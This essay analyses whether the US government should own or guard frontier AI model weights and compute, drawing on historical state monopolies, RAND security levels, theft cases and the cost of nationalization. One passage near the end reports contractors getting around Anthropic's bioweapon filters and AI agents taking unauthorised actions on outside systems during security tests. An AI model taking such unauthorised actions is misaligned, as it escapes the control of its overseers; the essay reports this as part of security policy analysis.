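The controls probably did delay the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, as the intelligence agencies wanted. They also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers, including ones in the United States, into using them.

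### Why the conditions held in some cases and not others

| | Naval fuel | Smallpox virus | Other listed germs | Advanced military chips | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the plant | BWXT | US and Russian governments | Companies, universities and governments | IBM, then GlobalFoundries | No special plant needed |
| Owner of the material or design | US government | US and Russian governments | Mostly the laboratory | Mostly the government and its contractors | Mostly private authors |
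| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Vials only | Vials only | Yes, but they may miss hidden flaws | No |
| Who can make or supply it? | One company | Two authorised holders | Many laboratories | One trusted supplier in 2014 | Any good programmer |
| Civilian demand | Very small | None outside research | Vaccines, tests and treatments | Huge, for other chips | Huge |
| Has the knowledge spread? | Fuel designs are secret | Genome published | Widely | Among a few companies | Yes |

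Private custody is safer when the material can be counted, but smallpox and anthrax can both grow from a tiny sample. Governments treat them differently because anthrax still occurs in nature, and doctors and vets have to identify it. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 reports of listed germs and toxins that laboratories had identified through diagnosis and testing. No government could keep all of that work in two buildings. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, so a state monopoly on it hinders medicine very little.

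A government can supervise a single supplier more easily, but it also depends on that supplier more. BWXT could cause the Navy serious trouble by leaving the business, but its fuel plants would lose most of their value without the Navy. IBM did not depend on the Pentagon in this way, because the Pentagon's orders were tiny compared with the commercial market. Owning the chip designs did little to help the government, which had nowhere else to have the chips made.

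These cases don't show which factor matters most, because several factors tend to occur together. Encryption was impossible to count, easy to make, in great demand and already public, and any of these might have defeated the export controls. Advanced chips are a more informative case, because few companies could make them and the technique had not spread widely. The Pentagon still lost its leading-edge supplier, which suggests that a large civilian market can weaken the state's control even over technology very hard to copy.

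## Do weights and compute resemble what states have kept?

Weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but a training cluster is as hard to reproduce as an advanced chip plant, so the same arrangement would probably not suit both.

The table rates how closely model weights and training compute each resemble the things that governments have kept for themselves, such as nuclear weapons, smallpox virus and reserve ammunition plants. The rows combine the six criteria from law and economics, the legal test for work reserved to public employees, and some features that mattered in the historical cases.

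| | Weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, and recovery after theft | Disputed: uncountable, like germs, but also like encryption | Weak: countable, like reactor fuel, which companies may own |
| Harm that no inspector would catch | Strong | Weak |
| Sovereign work | Weak outside war and intelligence | Weak |
| Loyalty | Disputed | Weak |
| Specificity | Weak while several developers are close together | Disputed: the chips suit many users, but the state has no substitute at that scale |
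| Surge capacity | Weak: extra copies cost almost nothing | Strong: a new site takes years |
| Lasting value | Weak: months | Disputed: years for chips, decades for buildings and power lines |
| Civilian demand | Weak: very large | Weak: very large |
| Need for innovation | Weak: very high | Disputed: high for chips, low for buildings and power |
| Cost | Weak: the price of the whole company | Disputed: expensive, but the state can borrow cheaply |

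### Copying, counting and theft

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up one terabyte if the developer stores each number in one byte. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so a trillion is only a convenient round figure. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second could move the file in the time it takes to drink a coffee:

10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

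At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take about nine days, so a developer that throttles outgoing traffic gives its security staff more time to notice the theft. An insider could also carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

The thief would then need chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the file, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave some memory for the calculations. The two servers draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, while the New Carlisle campus can draw about 1,037 megawatts, roughly 50,000 times as much. A stolen model could therefore run in a basement, even though a campus the size of New Carlisle would be impossible to hide. It could serve only a few users there, but that would be enough for a hacker or someone trying to make a weapon.

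Nuclear-style accounting fails for weights because copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. An inspector can confirm that the file on a server matches a registered one and can read the access logs, but can't show that no other copy exists. Police who recover a stolen drive likewise don't know how many copies the thief has already made. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors of possible theft by governments, state-backed hackers, its own employees and spies who might get hired under a false identity.

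In this respect weights are closer to germs and secrets than to uranium, but that doesn't settle who should hold them. Governments confined the smallpox virus to two laboratories but failed to contain encryption. One large difference was that far more people could create encryption themselves. So far only a few companies can train a frontier model, though others have been quick to catch up.

Compute is far easier to watch. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that to find a frontier training run, a government has to look for huge, expensive buildings that belong to or serve perhaps five to ten companies. The supply chain for compute is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

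Belfield proposed that owners of large data centres report how they use their chips, and that inspectors later check the reports on site. He also described a spot check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run may fail to respond in time, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Both methods depend on frontier training continuing to need enormous, concentrated clusters. Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make them much less useful.

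Training compute is easy to count, which is usually a reason for the state to control it. But this weakens the case for state ownership, as it did for reactor fuel in 1964, because the state can track compute that private developers own. Licences, inspections and the power to requisition should work at least as well for a very large data centre as for reactor fuel.

### Harm, sovereign work and loyalty

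Weights most resemble what states have kept in their potential for hidden harm. A developer in a hurry could shorten its safety tests or loosen a safeguard, and outsiders might find out only after someone had misused the model. In Hart and colleagues' model, a private owner does worst in this situation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

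That admission also limits the argument. If the developer can't measure the danger, a ministry that took over the weights couldn't measure it either, at least not at first. Public ownership removes the pressure to earn a profit but doesn't improve the science of testing. Neighbours can notice the everyday harms of a data centre, such as noise, pollution and strain on the power grid, and ordinary regulation can deal with them.

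Neither training a model to write software nor running a data centre exercises sovereign power. The legal test matters more when an army or intelligence agency uses the model. Officers may use a contractor's equipment if they direct the operation themselves, but a model that selects targets, or refuses to, makes some decisions the law reserves for officials. Such uses are a small part of what the models do for now, and the government can address the problem by deciding where to use them.

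Loyalty is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose, developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The list does not include loyalty to the United States. An official planning for war will see that omission as a defect, while someone who fears what a government might do with the weights will see it as a safeguard. Compute raises fewer questions of loyalty. A landlord who supplies power and chips could cut off the state in a crisis or spy on a tenant, but a contract can name both risks in advance.

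### Substitutes and emergencies

A private owner can force its terms on the state only if the state has no other supplier, and at present several developers could supply it with a model. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes leads among the top developers that last weeks or even days. If one developer gained a large and lasting lead, the government would be in the position it was in with USEC, and the rating in the table would have to change.

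The case for a state reserve is much stronger for compute than for weights. An army that needs a thousand more copies of a model can make them the same afternoon, but it can't run them without chips, which will be busy with commercial work. New sites take years to build. Ammunition posed a similar problem in 1940, but private TNT plants barely existed then, whereas private clusters are already running. jhallard estimates that a government could turn existing capacity over to another developer within weeks, if that developer was able to operate it. A state reserve is therefore worth its cost only if officials doubt that they could get priority on private machines when they needed it. The case is easier to make for a smaller reserve that handles secret work every day.

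### How fast weights lose value

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the plutonium in the first bombs would still be dangerous today. The advantage of holding a model's weights fades much faster. Epoch AI estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months, so a model that only one company can offer in January may have a free equivalent by May.

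According to jhallard, a model that the government extracts from an unwilling company is a "depreciating asset". He says it falls behind other closed models within a quarter, and within a year it risks falling behind what a skilled hobbyist can run at home. He makes an exception for military work in which reliability matters more than having the best model.

This weakens the case for long-term state custody. Guarding last year's models would be expensive and protect very little, because others could download something similar. To stay ahead, the state would have to take custody of every new model as it appeared, and would soon be managing the people and machines that produce the models. Short-term custody makes more sense, because four months is long enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws that a new model can find, though it's a short time to prepare vaccines.

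The four-month figure is also uncertain. It is an average over general tests, and the lag in a specific dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. It depends on companies continuing to publish their weights and on governments letting them. It also leaves out models that developers have not released. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If the developers agree and hold these models back, the real lag will be longer than the lag between released models, and custody of the weights will matter more.

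Chips last longer than model weights. Companies usually write off servers over five or six years, and a data center's land, buildings and grid connections keep their value for decades. These are the parts of the AI industry that most resemble a state arsenal.

### Commercial demand

Most of the things that states have kept had few other buyers, whereas AI has many. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025 (Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026)). More than 11,900 of its customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)).

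These figures are reliable by the industry's standards, because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the third-quarter numbers are unaudited. The evidence on OpenAI is much weaker. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. Annualised revenue also extrapolates from a recent period to a full year. On that basis Anthropic's third quarter would come to about $68 billion (4 × $16.96 billion), more than it has ever earned in twelve months. But even if OpenAI's true figure were half what was reported, the market would be far larger than anything in naval fuel or smallpox research.

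A government that took exclusive custody of the weights would have to run a commercial service for all these customers or cut them off. Taking the clusters would pose the same problem, because the chips used for training also serve these customers. The Pentagon's experience with IBM suggests that a state has little influence over a supplier when its orders are small and other customers' orders are large.

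But the government could place larger orders. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in those nine months. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. An agency that spent $2–3 billion a year would have been among the company's biggest customers, for a tiny fraction of the price of buying it.

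### What a takeover would cost

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI developer to sell its shares on the stock market. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. The Paypers gives $1.3 trillion for existing shares and $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which also counts shares that people have the right to receive. A buyer would have to pay those people too, so the higher figures are a better guide to what the company would cost.

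The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. Consumer prices have risen roughly 18.5-fold since then, so that is about $35 billion in 2026 dollars. Adjusting only for prices understates the size of the effort, because the US economy was smaller then. The project cost about 0.83% of 1945 US output ($1.9 billion ÷ $228 billion). The same share of today's roughly $32 trillion economy would be around $270 billion. The last column compares each sum with federal spending of about $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026.

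| | 2026 dollars | Share of one year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, adjusted for prices ($1.9 billion × 18.5) | $35 billion | 0.5% |
| Manhattan Project, same share of the economy (0.83% × $32 trillion) | $270 billion | 3.6% |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion | 0.9% |
| Google's capital spending planned for 2026 | $200 billion | 2.7% |
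| Anthropic's market value | $1,750 billion | 24% |

Buying Anthropic would cost as much as 50 Manhattan Projects on the first measure and between six and seven on the second. Matching a year of Google's building programme would cost nearly six on the first and less than one on the second. The federal government could afford that year of building if Congress wanted it badly enough, but it would have to pay again the next year.

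The government would recover some of the purchase price through Anthropic's cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus by the commentator thezvi, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. The share sale and private placements then raised another $107 billion, nearly all of it for the company (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). Subtracting this cash leaves a net price of about $1.5 trillion. The government would also take on about $895 billion in spending commitments, up from close to $800 billion in the October prospectus, and a further $150–175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. Unlike ordinary debts, these bring the company capacity in return, but the government would have to pay for that capacity even if it didn't use it.

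The price also changes quickly. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $183 billion just over a year before the October filing and at $965 billion in May. On its first day of trading, its value rose above $2 trillion, then fell by about $260 billion before the market closed, a loss of more than seven times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Serious talk of a seizure would presumably lower the price, and compensation law would determine what the government then owed.

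Most of this money would buy expected profits from models that don't exist yet. Abecassis and colleagues project a cost of about $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026. A government that only wants today's weights could pay for a licensed copy and leave the original with the company, which isn't possible with a bomb or a shell factory. If it wants compute, it can build or lease a cluster without buying a developer. It can usually borrow more cheaply than a company, which matters most for assets that last decades. A government that bought only Anthropic would still compete with OpenAI, Google and the others.

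### Would the staff stay?

Critics of nationalization often reply that the assets would be worth little without the developer's staff. jhallard argues that a developer's files can be transferred, but much of its most valuable knowledge is tacit, consisting of unwritten hunches about which experiments to run and why a training run went wrong. A new owner would have no fixed recipe to follow. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and, as of early 2026, had still not caught up.

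The essay traces how a forced takeover might go wrong, in what jhallard calls a thought experiment. The government makes a company remove a model's refusals to help with certain military tasks. A few senior safety researchers resign in protest, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors begin to worry about politics, so the company struggles to raise money for the chips it has promised to buy. The government guarantees its debts in exchange for board seats and more secret work. Security clearances then divide the staff, customers leave, and the state ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

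Each step is plausible, but nothing shows that one leads to the next. The strongest part is that employees are free to leave. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and many of the researchers are already rich. Anthropic's share sale will create thousands more millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers. China faces the same danger, according to the Cairo Review, because a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

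The usual reply is that the staff don't have to work for the state. DuPont employed engineers at Hanford, and the University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, makes a similar point about today's government supercomputers. He thinks hiring is the biggest obstacle to a public AI programme, because experts want competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and the government struggles to offer all of these. But he thinks the contractors who run the national laboratories have worked well with the technology industry for decades.

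Wartime practice only partly supports the reply. The scientists at Los Alamos believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and nobody else was hiring bomb designers, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes the new arrangement could be working for a competitor within a week. Within months of the war's end, many of the Los Alamos scientists had returned to universities, including the director, Robert Oppenheimer. The laboratory recovered and its scientists designed the hydrogen bomb, but that took years.

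Stock pay poses a problem that the wartime contractors did not face on this scale. Much of an AI researcher's pay is in stock, which is worth a lot because investors expect the company to own its future models. If the state took title to those models and paid the company a management fee, the stock would lose most of its value, and the government would have to replace it with cash. Little of this applies to compute. Anthropic already rents most of its hardware, and its researchers would keep the same employer, shares and work if the company rented it from the Energy Department. Contractor operation therefore answers the staff objection much better for clusters than for weights.

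In jhallard's scenario, the first resignations come after the government dictates how the model must behave, before it owns anything. If that is right, government control over the model's use drives people out, and a government that took over decisions about release without taking ownership could lose the same people. A contractor arrangement wouldn't prevent this either, though a state owner that left the research and the rules of use alone might lose few.

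The staff's bargaining power may not last. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code that month, according to Financial Express. The code figure is weak evidence about the most senior researchers, because they also decide what to try next. But jhallard concedes that if AI takes over enough of the research, control will move to a small group of executives, and governments have long experience of managing executives. A government that waited until then might gain what it would have destroyed by acting too early.

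### Would progress slow down?

Adam Thierer makes the broader case against state ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer sees competition as a way to find out which ideas work, since many firms try different things and customers choose among them. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and experimentation would dwindle. He prefers to address the risks through broad taxes and general regulations.

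The wartime plants don't fit Thierer's argument well. Contractors built the Lake City cartridge plant and Hanford's first reactor remarkably fast, and the state owned both. But the government knew what it wanted and would pay almost anything for it. The Manhattan Project's leaders also pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, which gave them some of the variety that Thierer expects from a market. Peacetime examples support him better. The NSA's own chip plant fell behind commercial technology, and the operators of the Army's ammunition plants see little reason to modernise them.

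Frontier AI partly resembles both. Adding chips to a cluster is an engineering job with a known goal, much as Hanford was. Finding the next training method or a use that customers will pay for is closer to what Thierer describes. State ownership would probably do more damage to this second kind of work, which goes into the weights.

Thierer assumes that slower progress is bad, but some developers no longer agree. Ya Libnan reports that on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture"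 because large companies can absorb the cost of such rules and start-ups can't. Sacks may be right about the incentive, but Anthropic also chose to delay its own model.

Amodei's proposal requires authority over release but no transfer of ownership. Its pause at a chosen point would leave time for testing, whereas the delays Thierer and jhallard fear, from clearances and procurement rules, would slow safety work along with everything else. Either kind of delay would shorten the American lead over Chinese developers, which jhallard put at about seven months in early 2026. A 90-day pause would cut that lead by three months unless the Chinese developers paused too.

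## Would a state or a company guard the weights better?

A foreign agency that copied the weights of the best American model would end the American lead at once and could remove the safeguards from its copy. Governments were keeping secrets from foreign spies long before AI companies existed, but that experience may not make them better guardians, because much of the work of guarding a file falls to whoever runs the computers that hold it, and governments have lost dangerous files too.

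### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for weight security. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 6 government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing employees, getting a spy hired and seizing the building with soldiers. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and the researchers then worked out what it would take to stop each class.

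| Level | Attacker | Some of the safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
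| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

Each level adds safeguards to those of the levels below it, because an intelligence agency may already know a secret flaw in any one safeguard.

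RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. Commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and developers would need equipment that didn't exist yet.

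The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, some thought SL3 safeguards would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people. A law that simply required "SL5" would leave these disagreements unresolved.

### A design for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the top level, SL5, would require. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote it with contributions from security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding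 to.

The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", closed-off parts of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility and run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Shielded cabinets would block radio emissions that a spy could read. Nobody would be allowed to work alone in the protected rooms, and the hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave.

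That last safeguard works well for a file as large as a frontier model. A link limited to 0.77 megabits per second would need about four months to carry a one-terabyte file, roughly as long as Epoch AI thinks open models take to catch up:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 770,000 bits per second ≈ 10.4 million seconds, or 120 days.

The same link could carry text answers to about 480 people at once, if each received 50 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes per token. That would be enough for an internal research team but far too little for a service with millions of customers. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, and halving its size would halve the time needed to copy it. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very effective and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

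The SL5 draft covers training and a developer's own use of its models, but doesn't explain how to serve customers over the internet. RAND also exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation. So security at this level depends more on whether the holder sells access than on who the holder is. A ministry and a company would be equally exposed if they sold a model to millions of people, and could isolate it equally well if they kept it for internal research.

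Isolation would also slow the work. Large amounts of data would have to be carried between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Some of the protection has to be built into the chips, so developers would need to persuade manufacturers, years in advance, to include it.

### What developers have promised

Developers seem to be well short of SL5. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the task force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. Developers don't publish their levels, so this is one well-placed person's guess, and it is now old.

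That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). "Level 3" refers to Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, and had designed them mainly to stop non-state attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace world-leading weapons specialists or automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to keep its protections at least as strong as they are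 now and to complete some "moonshot" research projects on security. It had started two of these by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

Thiergart and colleagues think a developer close to fully automating AI research needs SL5, one level higher than Anthropic recommends for the same capability. Their argument is better because such a model would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which SL4 is not designed to stop. Under Anthropic's own policy, the defence should also hold against thieves backed by top-tier states.

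Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Anthropic's policy provides for at least one disinterested outside expert to review its risk reports. That is useful, but a weaker test than hiring a skilled team to try to steal the weights, which RAND expects from SL3 upwards. Anthropic also removes details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its board, its trustees and its full-time employees. The reason is sensible, but everyone else has to take the company's word. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent rating on RAND's scale.

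### What only a state can supply

| Safeguard | What a company can do alone | What a state can add | How it could do so without title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on attackers | Study its own logs and published attacks | Secret knowledge of foreign agencies' methods | Briefings for cleared staff |
| Vetting | Interviews, lawful private records, monitoring at work | Searches of police and intelligence files | A classified contract or a new law |
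| Protected sites | Strong walls, shielding, private guards | Defence against an armed attack by another state | Police or military protection for a private site |
| Punishment | Dismissal and lawsuits | Arrest, prison and sanctions | Existing criminal law |
| Daily security | Nearly all of it | Minimum standards and inspections | Licences or contracts |

The intelligence may be the most valuable of these. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans its defences from published cases could miss the methods that matter most. Belfield also expects developers to need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies at the top of SL4 and at SL5.

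Vetting is harder for a private employer than for a state. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US security clearance applicants. The company would check the answers against records it can lawfully obtain, and interview those who need the most sensitive access. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be good enough. They suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law, none of which would require it to own the weights.

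The FBI already checks people who work with anthrax in private laboratories, and the company BWXT guards weapons-grade uranium at its own plants. The rules for cleared companies cover only classified work, so extending them to privately developed weights might require legislation. Strict vetting would exclude many foreign researchers whether they worked for a company or a ministry, because US clearances normally require citizenship.

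The Cairo Review considers state ownership less likely than an arrangement of this kind, in which private developers accept clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, makes a related proposal for a national effort to reach SL5.

The rest depends on whoever runs the system each day. Someone has to install software updates, remove access from people who no longer need it and notice suspicious logins. RAND warns that a thief can defeat a well-protected system by finding a less protected copy of the weights. If the state took ownership and hired the developer to run the system, the same employees would still do this work. As owner, the state could impose safeguards that slow research without bargaining for them. But a security rule for all developers would do the same, and it would also solve the competitive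 problem that Anthropic describes.

### Thefts and leaks from companies

At least two developers have lost control of advanced models. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from copies that the developers had shared outside the company.

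The best-known espionage case involves technology for compute. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* describes the charges against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer arrested in March 2024. Prosecutors said he uploaded 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023, many of them containing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers. For most of that time, a Chinese company was secretly paying him $14,800 a month. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Google has a strong reputation for security, but Ding was able to copy files for a year.

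In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), OpenAI found the recorder on September 30, plugged into a USB port behind a television, about two days after someone put it there. Security staff reportedly found a second recorder in the engineer's bag on October 5. These are allegations. The charge carries up to five years in prison.

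OpenAI said it had no sign that the employee charged with bugging its headquarters had taken weights, source code or customer data (Quinn, *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*). Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go, but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. OpenAI found the device and identified a suspect, and the FBI made the arrest, which roughly matches the division of labour in the table.

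People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it the same day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that developers' AI agents also took unauthorised actions on outside systems during security tests in 2026, including one test run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

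### Thefts and leaks from governments

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had copied its files on about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. A month later it said they had also taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Many of these were completed SF-86 forms, which list relatives, debts, foreign contacts and past drug use. American officials blamed China. The agency's inspector general had been criticising its security for years, and its director resigned after the breach.

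If the state vetted AI researchers, it would hold a central file on everyone with access to frontier weights. A foreign agency that obtained the file could use it to decide whom to bribe or blackmail.

The Shadow Brokers case is closer to a theft of weights, because a hacking tool is also a file that anyone can copy and use. In August 2016 a group using that name began releasing the NSA's hacking tools. In April 2017 it published EternalBlue, which could break into Windows computers, and two pieces of malicious software, WannaCry and NotPetya, soon used it. RAND reports that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries that May, and that NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion or more of damage from June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many people hadn't installed it. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

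The CIA lost hacking tools that WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017. An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, found that the unit responsible for the tools had put building new ones ahead of protecting them. People make the same complaint about AI companies. The review also said that if the thief had secretly given the tools to another state, the CIA might still not have known they were gone.

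### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

A list of thefts includes only those that somebody noticed and made public. RAND says most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. The Shadow Brokers wanted attention, but an agency that had stolen a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Nobody knows how many attacks failed, either. A hypothetical agency that stopped 99% of 1,000 serious attacks would suffer ten thefts, while a company that stopped half of four attacks would suffer only two despite its much worse defence. Intelligence agencies have also had decades to accumulate failures, whereas frontier weights have been worth a major espionage effort for only a few years.

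The cases show that neither states nor companies reliably protect what they hold. They also suggest that the access given to employees, partners and contractors is a source of risk. Ding was an insider, Meta and Mistral lost control of copies they had shared, and hackers entered the Office of Personnel Management's systems with a contractor's login. A new owner would still have to give such people access.

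### One store or several?

A government could store the weights of all the leading models in one place, so it would have fewer places to defend and could put its best guards and engineers there. But a thief who got in could take everything, and hostile intelligence agencies would know where to concentrate their efforts.

Suppose that five developers each hold one leading model, and that each has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year. These figures are also invented. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is

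1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A single store would therefore make such a theft more likely only if its annual risk of a break-in were more than four times that of one developer. But one break-in would expose all five models, so the expected number of stolen models would rise once the store's annual risk exceeded 5%.

Whether it is safer to keep the models in one store or several depends on what the thief wants. The leading models are only weeks apart in capability, so a state trying to catch up would gain most of what it needed from the first model it stole, which favours a single store. A state looking for weaknesses in the models used by American banks and hospitals would learn something new from each one, which favours storing them separately.

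The 23% figure also depends on the five developers' risks being independent, but they use similar chips and rent from the same few cloud companies, so they may share flaws. If any flaw that let thieves into one developer let them into all five, the chance of losing at least one model would be only 5%, and a central store would be safer only if it were better defended than an ordinary developer. It might be, but it would also attract the effort that hostile agencies now divide among five targets.

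Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government brought development of the most advanced AI into one project under its direct control, but takes no position on whether it should. She accepts that companies may be unable to defend against a determined state without government help, but warns that a careless or insecure central project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

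A central store is useful only if the weights stay in it. AWS keeps copies of the models it sells in every region where it offers them, and a government that took ownership of the weights but continued the service would need those copies too. Unreleased models are much easier to confine. RAND already recommends, from Security Level 2 (SL2) upwards, that a developer keep every copy on a small number of monitored systems. A government could make that a legal requirement for unreleased models, inspect the sites and bar any site from holding more than one developer's weights.

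## What can the US government already require of private developers?

The US government would need a law or a contract to confine unreleased weights to a few inspected sites. It already has broad powers over private property, production and exports, but Congress granted most of them long before large AI models existed. Congress designed these powers for factories, machines and goods, so they suit compute better than weights.

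### Taking ownership

Eminent domain is the state's power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means the market price. The President needs authority from Congress to use this power. Existing laws let agencies take land and buildings for approved purposes, which could include a data centre. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the President to requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Taking a developer's shares or files would probably need a new law.

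When courts set compensation for a taking, they ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes. The government therefore couldn't threaten Anthropic, wait for its market value to fall, and pay the lower price. In practice, the two sides would argue over how much of the fall came from the threat.

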